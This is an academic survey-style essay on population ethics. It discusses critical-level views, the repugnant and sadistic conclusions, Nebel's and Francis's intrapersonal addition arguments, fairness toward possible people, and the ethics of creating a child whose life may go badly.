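Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, thinks the charge of greediness rests on an ambiguity in "neutral". If a neutral change left the world exactly as good as before, combining it with a loss would make the world worse. But the intuition is only that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse, which doesn't settle whether the addition and a loss together make it worse. This is a fair defence of the intuition's consistency, but it also concedes Broome's practical point that we can't ignore changes in population when we evaluate road safety or global warming.

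Rabinowicz adds that Broome's own theory has much the same problem. Broome holds that there is a single critical level but that its exact position is indeterminate. Suppose it could be 1 or 3, and compare two people at levels 30 and 40 with a population of 102 people at level 3. If the critical level is 1, the populations' values are 68 and 204, so the larger population is better. If it is 3, the values are 64 and 0, so the smaller one is better. Broome must therefore say that it is indeterminate whether a disaster for the original two people makes the world worse, which is hardly easier to believe than that the outcomes are incomparable.

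Broome also objects that incomparability needs an explanation here. Sartre's student faces a clash between different values, whereas a world with Leo just contains more of the same value. Rabinowicz answers with a theory on which one thing is better than another if we are required to prefer it. People may reasonably disagree about how good a life must be before they favour adding it to the world. If several thresholds are permissible, we aren't required to prefer the world with the extra life or the world without it, and the two needn't be equally good. A defender of the total view will ask why it is permissible not to prefer a world with an extra good life, which the theory doesn't explain.

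### The repugnant and sadistic conclusions

Critical levels appeal to many people because they block the repugnant conclusion that a hundred million people at level 1 are better than a million at level 80. With a critical level of 10, each person at level 1 makes the world worse by 9, so no number of them can outweigh the million. But people at level 11 each add 1, so more than 70 million of them would outweigh the million. Whether this is repugnant depends on how good a life at level 11 is.

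Raising the critical level makes that conclusion easier to accept but leads to a different one. Suppose the level is 65, high enough to favour Marta. Adding one person in agony at −100 then changes the value of the world by −165, while adding 17 people with good lives at level 55 changes it by −170. On this view, it would be better to add the person in agony. McMahan's weaker asymmetry also risked implying this sadistic conclusion, but here it arises even though we weigh goods and harms within a life equally.

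A critical range from 0 to 65 avoids both conclusions as stated. Lives at level 1 no longer outweigh the million lives at level 80, and the 17 good lives are no longer worse than the one life in agony. But the 17 good lives aren't better either, and Rabinowicz acknowledges that this may also seem implausible.

Thornley's most powerful objection is that, with a range, adding enough mildly happy people can stop a blissful population from being better than one in agony. With the narrow range from 0 to 4, ten people at level 100 are better than ten people at −100. But suppose the blissful group also includes 1,000 people at level 1, who have a little happiness and no suffering. If *q* is 4, the group's value falls from 960 to −2,040, which is below the −1,040 of the ten in agony. So the larger group's world isn't better than the world of the ten in agony, even though it contains nothing bad and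 theirs contains nothing good.

### The mere addition argument

We might think that the repugnant conclusion is a problem only for people who add up welfare. The mere addition argument reaches it without assuming the total view. Nebel (2019), in *An Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, who later builds a one-person version, gives these figures:

| | Ten billion people | Another 9.99 trillion people | Total welfare | Average |
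|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | never exist | 1 trillion | 100 |
| A+ | 111 | 1 | 11.1 trillion | 1.11 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 20 trillion | 2 |

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz used these steps to show what comparativism may imply. A+ seems better than A, and Z seems better than A+, so Z seems better than A.

Nebel's version assumes only that the existence of the extra people, who live in a distant corner of the universe, doesn't cancel the benefit to the original ten billion. Unlike the earlier argument, it doesn't assume that existing is better for the extra people than never existing.

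On critical-level and critical-range views, the step from A to A+ is not an improvement. With a critical level of 10, A is worth 0.9 trillion and A+ is worth −88.9 trillion, so adding the distant strangers outweighs a large gain for everyone else and makes the outcome very bad. With a range from 0 to 10, A and A+ are incomparable. This is an example of greediness, because adding the strangers prevents a gain of 11 for each of ten billion people from making A+ better than A.

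The average view, on which a population is better the higher its average welfare, also rejects this step, but it leads to the sadistic conclusion. In *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, Sakamoto (2024) starts with ten people at level 10. Adding a hundred people at level 1 lowers the average to about 1.8, while adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 9. So on the average view, it is better to add the person whose life is bad.

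Philosophers such as Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer accept the repugnant conclusion. Nebel, who would like to avoid it, says the debate about mere addition is close to a stalemate.

### Lives that are neither good nor bad for anyone

Neutral ranges cause problems largely because a life can be good for the person who lives it without making the world better. In 2009 Rabinowicz suggested a way to remove this mismatch, which *Getting Personal* (2022) develops. On his proposal, a life in the neutral range is neither better nor worse for the person than never existing. Some of these lives can still be better than others, because all of them are incomparable with never existing. The proposal therefore needs a form of comparativism.

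Gustafsson reaches a similar view by arguing that if things can be incomparable in value, some are neither good, bad nor neutral. He calls these "undistinguished". The slightest improvement would make a neutral life good, but an undistinguished life can get somewhat better and still not be good.

Suppose the lives between 0 and 10 are undistinguished. Then every good life is above 10 and makes the world better, and every bad life is below 0 and makes it worse, so the sadistic conclusion doesn't follow. Enough lives at level 11 still outweigh a million at 80, but this is less repugnant because even the worst good life is far better than any bad one.

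However, the proposal still implies that the fertility treatment is better than Marta's operation, because it is better at every critical level from 0 to 10. To change that, we would have to extend the range beyond 60, and then a life of 60 happy years would be no better for Marta than never existing. Greediness also remains, since one person at −100 isn't worse than 23 people at level 5, even if those 23 people never suffer.

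Thornley's solution is to look for incomparability in the trade-offs within a life. He imagines a child who may have jelly only after eating a hundred peas. The trade may be neither worth making nor worth refusing, and this may still be true with ninety-nine peas. So there may be no exact rate at which good things make up for bad ones.

In a simple version of this view, we subtract *r* units for each unit of bad in a life, where *r* can take a range of values. If *r* ranges from 1 to 4, Leo's life, with 100 units of good and 20 of bad, is worth between 20 and 80. It is good at every rate, so adding him makes the world better. If *r* could be as high as 6, his life would be worth −20 at that rate, and adding him would be neither better nor worse than adding nobody. A life with some happiness and no suffering is good at every rate, so adding mildly happy people, however many, no longer stops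 bliss from being better than agony. But this view keeps only part of the intuition of neutrality, because adding a life can be neutral only if that life mixes good and bad.

### An argument against incomparability

All these proposals assume that outcomes can be incomparable. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, argue that they can't be. We can illustrate their argument with the critical range from 0 to 4 and a coin toss that decides whether Amy and Bobby exist:

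| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Amy at 2, no Bobby | Bobby at 2, no Amy |
| Gamble 2 | Amy at 3, Bobby at 2 | neither exists |

Two principles give opposite verdicts:

- *Personal Good:* if everyone is equally likely to exist under both gambles, and one gamble offers some people better prospects and nobody worse ones, it is better. Amy and Bobby each have a 50 per cent chance of existing either way, but Amy would be better off under gamble 2. So gamble 2 is better.
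- *Negative Dominance:* a gamble can be better only if at least one of its possible outcomes is better than some possible outcome of the other. Gamble 1 always leads to one person, and gamble 2 leads to two or none. On the critical-range view, all these outcomes are incomparable, so gamble 2 isn't better.

Tarsney and colleagues think that people who believe in incomparability should probably reject Negative Dominance. A critical-range view gives them a way to do so. If we average each gamble's value over heads and tails, gamble 1 is worth 2 − *q* and gamble 2 is worth 2.5 − *q*, so gamble 2 is worth more at every critical level. Awkwardly, this means we should choose gamble 2 even though we know that, however the coin lands, its outcome won't be better than gamble 1's.

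### Avoiding both conclusions

Without incomparability, we need a complete ranking of populations. Sakamoto proves that such a ranking can avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusion while satisfying standard conditions of fairness and efficiency. In the simplest version, a population's value has two parts. One rises with total welfare but never passes a ceiling. The other is the geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of all *n* people's welfare levels, which counts as zero if anyone's welfare is zero or less.

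Suppose the ceiling is 10. A million people at level 80 then have a value of more than 80. People at level 1 have a geometric mean of 1, so their value stays below 11 however many there are. The repugnant conclusion therefore doesn't follow. Adding people with good lives is also never worse than adding people with bad ones, because a bad life lowers the total and reduces the geometric mean to zero.

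Sakamoto doesn't recommend this ranking. Under it, adding one person at level zero to a utopia of trillions lowers the utopia's value from above 80 to below 10, so a world with a single inhabitant at level 11 would be better.

Stricter requirements rule out even this solution. Suppose that whenever one group of people is better than another, adding the better group to any population is also better. Then if adding someone at level 10 leaves one population's value unchanged, it does so for every population. So we can add 999 million people at level 10 to a million people at level 80 without making the world better or worse. Sharing the welfare equally then puts everyone at 10.07, which isn't worse on a modest assumption about equality. A billion people just above the critical level are therefore at least as good as a million at 80. A higher critical level makes this more acceptable, but then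 any number of people just below that level is worse than one person at it.

Arrhenius (2000) proved that no theory of population can satisfy all of a list of plausible conditions. In the survey *Population axiology*, Greaves concludes from such results that choosing a theory seems to mean choosing which intuition to give up.

Broome gives up neutrality about outcomes, but he suggests that part of the intuition may still hold as a view about our responsibilities. If the hospital has a responsibility to care for Marta but none to add people to the world, it may be right to operate on her even if the world would be better with Leo in it.

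## The expected welfare of someone who may never exist

Fertility treatment often fails, so the hospital can usually offer only a chance that Leo will exist. If his 80 happy years count for something, we also need to know how much a chance of those years counts.

### Multiplying a life by the chance of living it

R. M. Hare (1975), in *Abortion and the Golden Rule*, starts from the rule that we should do to others what we are glad others did to us. Most of us are glad that our mothers didn't abort us and that our parents conceived us, so Hare thinks the rule gives us reasons to conceive children as well as reasons not to abort them. If you have a duty to open a door that needs two keys, he says, it makes no difference that one key is already in the lock and the other is still in your pocket.

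These reasons conflict for Hare's couple, who can have either the child the woman is carrying or a later one. He tells them to weigh the two children's interests by imagining that they will live as each child in turn, with "no life at all" as one possible outcome. They should also allow for each child's chance of coming to exist. He puts the chance that a fetus will become a living child at about 80 per cent in normal cases, and says the next child's chance may be much lower, because the parents may separate, become infertile or change their minds. So the couple should normally continue the pregnancy. But if this child would be severely disabled and the next would probably be happy, they may have reason to end it.

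Davies illustrates the method with different figures. If the couple continue the pregnancy, the disabled child, Carol, has a 95 per cent chance of being born. If they end it, Andrew has an 80 per cent chance. Suppose Andrew's welfare would be 80 and Carol's would be 10:

- End the pregnancy: 0.8 × 80 = 64.
- Continue the pregnancy: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5.

The couple should end the pregnancy. But if Carol's disability were milder and her welfare would be 68, the expected welfare from continuing the pregnancy would be 0.95 × 68 = 64.6. They should then have Carol because she is more likely to be born than Andrew, even though he would be happier.

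These sums leave something out. An expected value has to cover every possible outcome, and in some of these outcomes one or both children never exist. Let *n* be the value of never existing for the person concerned. With Carol at 68, the full sums are:

- End the pregnancy: 0.8 × 80 + 0.2*n* for Andrew, plus *n* for Carol, which makes 64 + 1.2*n*.
- Continue the pregnancy: 0.95 × 68 + 0.05*n* for Carol, plus *n* for Andrew, which makes 64.6 + 1.05*n*.

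The shorter sums are correct only if *n* is zero. If *n* were above 4, the couple should end the pregnancy after all. Noncomparativists believe that never existing has no value for a person, not even zero. If they are right, neither sum has an answer. Hare accepts that his method leads to the same population policies as the total view, on which someone who never exists adds nothing to the total. But this supports setting *n* at zero only for people who already accept the total view.

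Giubilini (2012), in *Abortion and the Argument from Potential*, objects that the method works only when somebody will exist either way. He agrees that when we choose which of several embryos to implant, we should consider how well each resulting child would fare. But abortion is typically a choice between one person and nobody. He thinks it makes no sense to say that we harm a possible person in such a choice, so asking "what if your mother had aborted you?" is irrelevant. He concludes that abortion is permissible even when the child would have had a good life.

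But it would be odd if the possibility of harming Andrew by never conceiving him depended on whether his parents would have another child instead. The distinction is also hard to apply when the outcome is uncertain. The couple will probably have one child whatever they do, but their chance of ending up childless is 5 per cent if they continue the pregnancy and 20 per cent if they end it. If we ignore the chance of childlessness and compare the two children, Andrew's 80 is higher than Carol's 68. If we include it and count never existing as zero, Carol's expected welfare is slightly higher than Andrew's.

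### Two measures of a person's prospects

We can therefore measure the prospects of someone who may never exist in two ways. One is to count never existing as zero and average over all the outcomes. The other is to average only over the outcomes in which the person exists, which gives her conditional expected welfare:

conditional expected welfare = expected welfare with never existing at zero ÷ probability of existing.

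| | Chance of existing | Welfare if born | Expected welfare, never existing at zero | Conditional expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew | 80% | 80 | 64 | 80 |
| Carol | 95% | 68 | 64.6 | 68 |
| Leo, if the treatment works half the time | 50% | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Leo, if it works one time in a hundred | 1% | 80 | 0.8 | 80 |

Noncomparativists can use the conditional measure because it doesn't require a value for never existing. The economist John Harsanyi, whom Nebel quotes, thought it was the only rational measure to use if he were unsure whether he would exist, because "only existing people can have real utility levels".

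The last two rows show that the conditional measure doesn't account for how likely the treatment is to work. On this measure, Leo's prospects are equally good whether the treatment works half the time or hardly ever, so the hospital couldn't prefer the more reliable treatment for his sake.

### Ann or Bob

In *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2016) ask how we should help a child when we don't know which child will be born. In their example, a couple live in a place where children have poor prospects. They will have one child, who is equally likely to be a girl, Ann, or a boy, Bob. You can help them move to one of two towns.

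| | Ann, if she is born | Bob, if he is born | Expected total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Second town | 40 | 80 | 60 |

Anyone who looks only at expected total welfare must be indifferent, since ½ × 40 + ½ × 80 is also 60. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey think you clearly should choose the first town. An extra 20 would be worth the same to either child, but they think giving it to Ann, who would otherwise be at 40, matters more than giving it to Bob, who would otherwise be at 60. They think preparing for climate change has the same structure if different people will be born depending on whether the Earth warms by two degrees or three.

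Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey would accept a risk like this if the same person stood to gain or lose from it. Suppose the couple will certainly have Ann, and in the second town she has an equal chance of ending up at 40 or at slightly more than 80. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey would choose the second town because it gives her the higher expected welfare. They define welfare so that a rational person who thinks only of her own interests always prefers the option with the higher expected welfare. If Ann ends up at 40, you can tell her that you did the best you could for her, which you couldn't say if the chance of 80 had been Bob's.

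So it matters whose prospects they are, and we need to decide how to measure them. If never existing counts as zero, Ann and Bob each have an expected welfare of 30 in the first town. In the second town, Ann's expected welfare is 20 and Bob's is 40. A rule that gives priority to the person with worse prospects then favours the first town, as Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey want.

A rule that favours the person with worse prospects goes wrong when we control who is likely to exist. Suppose you can create either Jane, whose welfare would be 72, or Kathy, whose welfare would be 70, and you can set the odds. If we count never existing as 0, making sure to create Jane gives her an expected welfare of 72 and Kathy 0, while tossing a coin gives them 36 and 35. The rule may then recommend something close to a coin toss. This would be fair if Jane and Kathy both existed and you had only one dose of a medicine.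 But here it seems clearly better to create Jane, because Kathy will then never exist and you can't have treated her unfairly.

Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey therefore use the conditional measure, on which Jane's prospects are 72 and Kathy's are 70 whatever the odds. They judge each outcome by how well people's lives actually go and by how good their conditional prospects were when we made the choice. An improvement in someone's prospects counts for less the better those prospects already are. Suppose, for example, that we add the square root of a person's conditional expected welfare to her actual welfare:

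- In the first town, the outcome is worth 60 + √60, or about 67.7, whoever is born.
- In the second town, it is worth 40 + √40 if Ann is born and 80 + √80 if Bob is. The average is about 67.6.

The first town is slightly better. But if both possible futures in the second town were Ann's, her conditional expected welfare would be 60 whichever one came about. The second town would then also be worth about 67.7, and any improvement to it, however small, would make it the better choice.

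### Equality between people who will never meet

Voorhoeve (2021), in *Equality for Prospective People*, later decided that this explanation leaves out Ann's best complaint, which is that her prospects in the second town are not only poor but also worse than Bob's, when you could have made them equal without giving anything up. Egalitarians usually object only to inequality between people who both exist at some time. Voorhoeve extends the idea to everyone who has a chance of existing, and gives more weight to inequality between people who are more likely to be born. The aim is to make the world equally welcoming to everyone who might be born. For instance, British statisticians project that boys born in 2019 will live 2.6 years less on average than girls. Voorhoeve thinks a couple planning to have one child can reasonably regret that inequality, even though they will never have both a son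 and a daughter.

He tests the choice of measure with a mother who will have either Fred, with a probability of one third, or George, with a probability of two thirds. We can make their lives equally good or give Fred a better one:

| | Fred's welfare | George's welfare | Fred's expected welfare, never existing at zero | George's expected welfare, never existing at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lives | 60 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
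| Better life for Fred | 90 | 45 | 30 | 30 |

Expected total welfare is 60 either way. If we count never existing as zero welfare and want to equalise expected welfare, we should give Fred a life twice as good as George's, to compensate him for being half as likely to exist. Voorhoeve finds it obvious that we shouldn't. This is a persuasive case against treating a low chance of existing as a disadvantage that calls for compensation.

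The view has more trouble with an objection from Nebel. A woman is equally likely to develop either of two conditions during pregnancy, and we must choose a treatment now:

| | Condition 1 | Condition 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | Hal at 91 | Ian at 31 |
| Treatment 2 | Ian at 90 | Ian at 30 |

Nebel argues that treatment 1 is better because it leads to a better outcome whichever condition she develops. Voorhoeve prefers treatment 2 as long as the resulting loss of welfare is small enough. Treatment 2 gives Ian a conditional expected welfare of 60, whereas treatment 1 gives him only 31 while giving Hal 91. Voorhoeve replies to Nebel that the value of an outcome depends partly on how fairly we distributed people's chances. If two patients need the same kidney, it can be right to hold a lottery even if the delay leaves both in pain for longer and the winner is the patient we would otherwise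 have chosen.

But both patients exist, and each has a claim to the kidney. Treatment 2 gives Hal no chance of existing, and if the mother develops condition 2, it leaves Ian worse off than treatment 1 would. It improves Ian's conditional prospects only because he would also be born, at 90, in the case where Hal would have been born under treatment 1. Yet on Voorhoeve's view, nobody has a claim to a greater chance of existing.

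### Sally's prospects

In the choices about Ann and Bob, Fred and George, and Hal and Ian, exactly one child would be born whatever we did. Nebel asks what a chance of existing is worth to someone who may be the only person affected. A couple plan to conceive by injecting a single sperm into an egg, from which only one person, Sally, could develop. If they go ahead as planned (option Z), her life will be painless but drab, and only just worth living. They can instead inject one of two substances along with the sperm, whose effects depend on facts they can't discover in advance. Nebel doesn't need exact welfare levels, but numbers make the choice easier to follow:

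| | State 1 (1 chance in 1,000) | State 2 (999 chances in 1,000) | Expected welfare, never existing at zero | Conditional expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | never exists | 0.1 | 100 |
| A+ | 110 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Z | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

He then argues as follows:

1. A+ is better for Sally than A. It makes her better off in the state where she would exist anyway, and in the other state it gives her a life worth living. Nebel calls the general claim that such a change is better for a person the Probable Addition Principle.
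2. Z is better for Sally than A+. It would be reckless to make her life almost certainly worse for so small a chance of a wonderful one. This follows from what he calls Minimal Prudence, on which a sure improvement to a drab life is better for a person than a sufficiently tiny chance of a wonderful life.
3. So Z is better for Sally than A.

The argument has the same structure as the mere addition argument, with Sally's possible futures in place of different groups of people. Its conclusion is that being certain to have a life barely worth living is better for a person than having a sufficiently small chance of a wonderful life and otherwise never existing. Nebel doesn't find this repugnant, but he thinks it leads to the repugnant conclusion.

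### From one person to a billion

Compare a million people at 100 with a billion people at 2.

1. Suppose we can ensure that a particular million people exist at 100.
2. Instead, we could pick a million people at random from a billion possible people and create them at 100. Whoever we picked, there would be a million people at 100, so the lottery is just as good.
3. In the lottery, each of the billion has one chance in 1,000 of existing at 100 and otherwise never exists. These are the prospects A gives Sally, so certainly existing at 2 is better for each of them.
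4. What is better for everyone who might exist is better overall. So creating all billion at 2 is better than the lottery.
5. So a billion people at 2 are better than a million at 100.

If one chance in 1,000 isn't small enough for the conclusion about Sally, we can use a smaller chance and a larger population.

The fourth step is an ex ante Pareto principle, which judges options by the prospects they give each person before we know the outcome. Nebel applies it only when everyone who might exist has the same prospects and everyone who does exist is equally well off, so there is no inequality to object to. His defense starts with a single possible person. If one option is better for the only person who might exist, it is surely better overall. It is hard to see why adding another possible person with the same prospects should change this, and if it never does, the principle holds for any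 number of people.

### Denying that A+ is better for Sally

Nebel regards the argument as a paradox because he is unwilling to accept the repugnant conclusion but isn't comfortable rejecting any of the premises. He thinks the Probable Addition Principle is the least plausible of them.

One way to reject it is to say that a life worth living can still be worse for Sally than never existing, if it falls below some critical level. But suppose her life is exactly at that level and we imagine it getting shorter and shorter. Its value falls towards zero, so it becomes worse for her than never existing. Yet if its length reached zero, she would never exist, and things would suddenly be better for her. Nebel finds this jump very unnatural.

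Noncomparativists have a better reason to reject the principle. They agree that A+ is better for Sally in state 1 and no worse for her in state 2, which may seem to be enough to make it better overall. But this reasoning would lead them in a circle. Suppose Sally has one of these three prospects, and the states are equally likely:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 5 | never exists |
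| Q | never exists | 10 | 5 |
| R | 5 | never exists | 10 |

Q is better for Sally than P in state 2 and, according to noncomparativists, no worse in the other states. By this reasoning, Q is better than P, R is better than Q, and P is better than R, so noncomparativists shouldn't reason this way. Comparativists can avoid this cycle and still accept the Probable Addition Principle, because they think A+ is better for Sally in both states.

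Noncomparativists still have to say how we should compare Sally's prospects when she might never exist. Suppose her mother is close to giving birth, and there is a 1 per cent chance that Sally won't survive the pregnancy whatever we do. If she survives, one option will give her a life at 100 and the other a life at −100. The first option is obviously better for her, despite the slight chance that she will never exist. So noncomparativists shouldn't say that we can compare her prospects only if she is certain to exist.

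A more promising idea is to use conditional expected welfare. Sally's conditional expected welfare is 100 under A and only 1.1 under A+, so A+ is worse for her and the argument fails at its first step. But the measure has absurd implications when lives are bad. Suppose the first option gives Sally a 10 per cent chance of existing at −100 and a 90 per cent chance of never existing. The second gives her a 10 per cent chance of −110 and a 90 per cent chance of −98. Her conditional expected welfare is −100 under the first and −99.2 under the second, so the measure ranks the second option higher, even though it guarantees her a miserable life.

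We could use the measure only for good lives, but Nebel has another objection that applies even then. Amy and Bobby are possible people, and the four states are equally likely:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Conditional expected welfare of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Amy at 19 | Bobby at 19 | Amy at 1 | Bobby at 1 | 10 |
| D | Amy at 20 | Bobby at 20 | both at 2 | both at 2 | 8 |

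C gives both people better prospects, conditional on existing. Yet we know in advance that whoever exists under C would have been better off under D. So C seems better ex ante, when we look at each person's prospects, but D seems better ex post, when we look at how people fare in each state. This conflict disappears if we count never existing as zero, because each person's expected welfare is then 5 under C and 6 under D. But on that measure A+ is better for Sally than A, and Z is better still.

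### A harder premise to deny

Francis (2023), in *Intrapersonal Arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion*, agrees that the Probable Addition Principle is open to doubt. Under A, Sally is certain to have a wonderful life if she exists, whereas under A+ she is almost certain to have a drab one, so it isn't crazy to think that A+ is worse for her.

But Francis shows that we can replace the principle with a more compelling one. Suppose one prospect gives a person some chance of existing and guarantees her a good life if she does, while another gives her some chance of existing and guarantees her a bad life if she does. The Conditional Value Principle holds that the first prospect is better for her. With a lottery like Nebel's, Francis uses this to show that any number of good lives is better than any number of bad ones. (Critical-level views reject this claim, which is why they lead to the sadistic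 conclusion.)

The rest of the argument moves from wonderful lives to drab ones in a series of steps. To illustrate it, imagine a million groups of possible people, with a million people in each, and an event that has one chance in 1,000 of happening:

| | If the event doesn't happen | If the event happens | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one particular group at 100 | the same group at 100 | |
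| 2 | a random group at 100 | a random group at 100 | equally good, since a million people exist at 100 either way |
| 3 | a random group at 101 | a random group at −1 | better for everyone who might exist |
| 4 | a random group at 101 | all the groups at 1 | better, because good lives replace bad ones |
| 5 | a random group at −1 | all the groups at 2 | better for everyone who might exist |
| 6 | all the groups at 2 | all the groups at 2 | better, because good lives replace bad ones |

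The move to row 5 is the surprising one. In row 4, each person has about one chance in a million of existing with welfare 101, because only one group exists if the event doesn't happen, and one chance in 1,000 of existing with welfare 1, because all the groups exist if it does. Since she is about 1,000 times as likely to have the drab life, a small improvement to it adds more to her expected welfare than keeping the wonderful life does. The result is that a trillion people at 2 are better than a million at 100.

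Switching to conditional expected welfare doesn't block this argument. Nobody's chance of existing changes in the moves to rows 3 and 5, so what is better for each person is the same on both measures. Francis concludes that opponents of the repugnant conclusion should reject the ex ante Pareto principle, unless they accept that we can't compare a person's prospects when her chances of existing differ.

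A shorter argument puts more pressure on the Pareto principle. Suppose there are 1,000 groups of a million people and 1,001 equally likely states:

| | Each of the first 1,000 states | The last state |
|---|---|---|
| M | a different group at 100 | all the groups at 1 |
| N | the same group as under M, but at 2 | all the groups at 100 |

Each person exists in exactly two of the states. Under M her welfare is 100 in one and 1 in the other, and under N it is 2 in one and 100 in the other. N is therefore better for everyone who might exist and, by the Pareto principle, better overall. But choosing N almost certainly means that a million people have drab lives when a million could have had wonderful ones. Francis finds this about as repugnant as the original conclusion, and the argument doesn't depend on a chain of comparisons or on any view about the value of a greater chance of existing.

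### Treating tiny probabilities as zero

Petra Kosonen, whose reply Francis summarises, argues that we should reject the Pareto principle if we think it is rational to ignore very small probabilities. Suppose we ignore any chance below one in a million, and a lottery will give a wonderful life to one of ten million possible people. Each person's chance is one in ten million, so we ignore it, and it can't outweigh even a slight but certain benefit to that person. But somebody is certain to have the wonderful life, and morally we can't ignore that. An option without the lottery could therefore be better for each person without being better overall.

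This explains how the Pareto principle could fail, but only when the chances are small enough to ignore. Each of the billion people at level 2 had a one in 1,000 chance of a wonderful life. Ignoring a chance that large would be reckless in ordinary life, where people wear seat belts because of much smaller risks. Kosonen's reply is therefore convincing only when the wonderful life is so good that the gamble would be bad for Sally only if her chance of getting that life were far smaller than one in 1,000.

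Another way to reject the Pareto principle is to claim that a wonderful life has value beyond its value for the person who lives it. Nebel suggests that we may care about love, creative work and sophisticated pleasures mainly as good things for the world to contain. That would explain why we are willing, for Sally's sake, to give up her small chance of enjoying them, but not to accept a world without them. If so, the complaint that utilitarians treat people as receptacles for value could also be made against those who reject the repugnant conclusion, because they put what a wonderful life contains ahead of the interests of everyone who might live.

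Nebel finds it morally perverse to care more about the things in people's lives than about the people. Francis leans towards keeping the Pareto principle and accepting the repugnant conclusion, partly because this also answers the mere addition argument, which doesn't rely on anyone's prospects. But rejecting the principle doesn't have to mean caring more about love or music than about people. Someone could want Sally to have the prospects that are best for her and still think it would be a great loss if nobody ever fell in love or wrote a symphony.

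## Creating a child whose life may turn out badly

Parents can't know how a child's life will go. Suppose a couple could have a daughter, Iris. There is a 99 per cent chance that her welfare would be 50, and a 1 per cent chance that an injury at birth would leave her in such pain that it would be −50. The choice affects nobody else. If we count both outcomes, her expected welfare is

0.99 × 50 + 0.01 × (−50) = 49.5 − 0.5 = 49.

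If we apply the procreation asymmetry to each outcome separately, we count only the −0.5 and ignore the 49.5. The couple then have a reason not to have Iris and no opposing reason. Since every child runs some risk of a bad life, ordinary procreation looks wrong.

The couple's wish for a child could easily outweigh 0.5. But it would do so just as easily if Iris had a 99 per cent chance of a life at zero rather than a happy one, and her chance of happiness is surely part of why it is permissible to have her. Reasons like the couple's wish may also be too weak on a larger scale. If a trillion people with Iris's prospects will live, about 10 billion of them will be miserable, and the same reasoning suggests we should let humanity end.

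A blog post, BMJ's *Children into this world?* (2022), gives a simpler "risk argument" against having children, which is that parents take an unacceptable gamble because any life can turn out not to be worth living. The author's colleagues object that anyone so timid about risk could do nothing at all, and the author admits that they may be right. This reply doesn't help with Iris, because the calculation that counts only the bad outcome weighs the 1 per cent chance of misery correctly. Its flaw is that it gives the 99 per cent chance of happiness no weight.

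### Averaging and cancelling

We could average Iris's possible welfare levels before we apply the asymmetry. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, tentatively accepts a principle of this kind, the Expectational Asymmetry. Under this principle, other things equal, we ought not to create people whose lives would be bad in expectation. We may create people whose lives would be good in expectation, but we needn't. Iris's expected welfare is 49, so the couple may have her.

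If Iris ends up with a welfare level of −50, her parents can tell her that the gamble was a good one for her. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey gave a similar answer to Ann, but Ann was going to exist anyway, and the safe option would have denied her the chance of a better life. If Iris's parents had chosen the safe option, she would never have existed, so she could not have missed out on anything.

The principle is also very permissive. The couple could have Iris even if her chance of misery were 49 per cent, because her expected welfare would still be 1. Thomas allows that we might be more averse to risk. If misery counted ten times as much as happiness, for example, the couple could have Iris only if the chance of misery were below about 9 per cent.

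The philosopher Rivka Weinberg, quoted in a review in Public Discourse, proposes a test that doesn't use a fixed weight. Under this test, parents may impose a risk on their child if it wouldn't be irrational for them to accept the same risk as a condition of their own birth, in exchange for permission to have children at that risk. Most people would probably accept a 1 per cent chance of misery on these terms and refuse a 49 per cent chance. But the test assumes that you will exist, so it doesn't compare the risk with never existing.

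Alternatively, we could keep the outcomes separate but let good ones cancel bad ones, much as the good in a life can cancel the bad in it. The 49.5 then cancels the 0.5, and the surplus doesn't count, so the couple have no reason either way. Pummer takes this approach. He considers the argument that we shouldn't risk creating someone like Iris, because doing so has a 99 per cent chance of being optional and a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. He replies that the large chance of happiness is a strong permitting reason, while the small chance of suffering is only a weak requiring reason.

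If Iris's chance of a good life can justify the risk of a bad one, perhaps it can also justify harming someone who already exists. Thomas finds it puzzling that creating good lives could justify creating bad ones but not harming existing people.

### When the unlucky child would be someone else

Suppose the danger is a genetic disease instead of an injury at birth. Whether the child has the disease depends on which egg and sperm join, and a different egg or sperm would produce a different child. The couple will probably have Iris, who would not have the disease, but they may instead have Otto, who would.

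| | 99 per cent chance | 1 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Injury at birth | Iris at 50 | Iris at −50 |
| Genetic disease | Iris at 50 | Otto at −50 |

Averaging each person's possible welfare levels no longer helps. Iris's prospects are excellent, but that is no reason to create her. Otto will be miserable if he exists, so the gamble is not a good one for him. If we judge each child's prospects separately, the couple may take the risk in the first row but not in the second, although their chance of having a miserable child is the same. Real couples face both kinds of risk, so ordinary procreation looks wrong again.

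We can avoid this result by letting good outcomes cancel bad ones, regardless of who exists in them. But Otto could reasonably object that Iris's happiness is irrelevant to him, especially since she will never exist if he does.

Thomas has an ingenious argument for treating the two rows alike. He calls whichever child the couple have "Firstborn" and the other possible child "Other". Firstborn then has a 99 per cent chance of being at 50 and a 1 per cent chance of being at −50, exactly like Iris in the first row. This looks like a trick, because "Firstborn" covers two different children, as "the couple's child" did in Parfit's case, and Thomas admits that it is suspicious. But the couple don't know who their child will be, and he cites an argument by the philosopher Anna Mahtani that it is not easy to say which names we should use when we are uncertain about people's identities.

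Someone who thinks a person's identity depends on a particular egg and sperm can answer that we should assign names by egg and sperm. They then have to explain why this should matter so much to the couple, who know only that there is one chance in 100 that their child will be miserable.

### Turning an uncertain choice into a certain one

Thomas develops this idea into a general method. He states three "supervenience principles", which specify when two choices are so alike that we must reach the same verdict about both. To apply them, we compare what each person would get under every available option. In the unlucky outcome, for instance, Iris would never exist under one option and would be at −50 under the other.

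- *Personwise Supervenience:* two choices are alike if each person has the same probability of facing each such combination. It doesn't matter whether two people are lucky in the same circumstances or in different ones.
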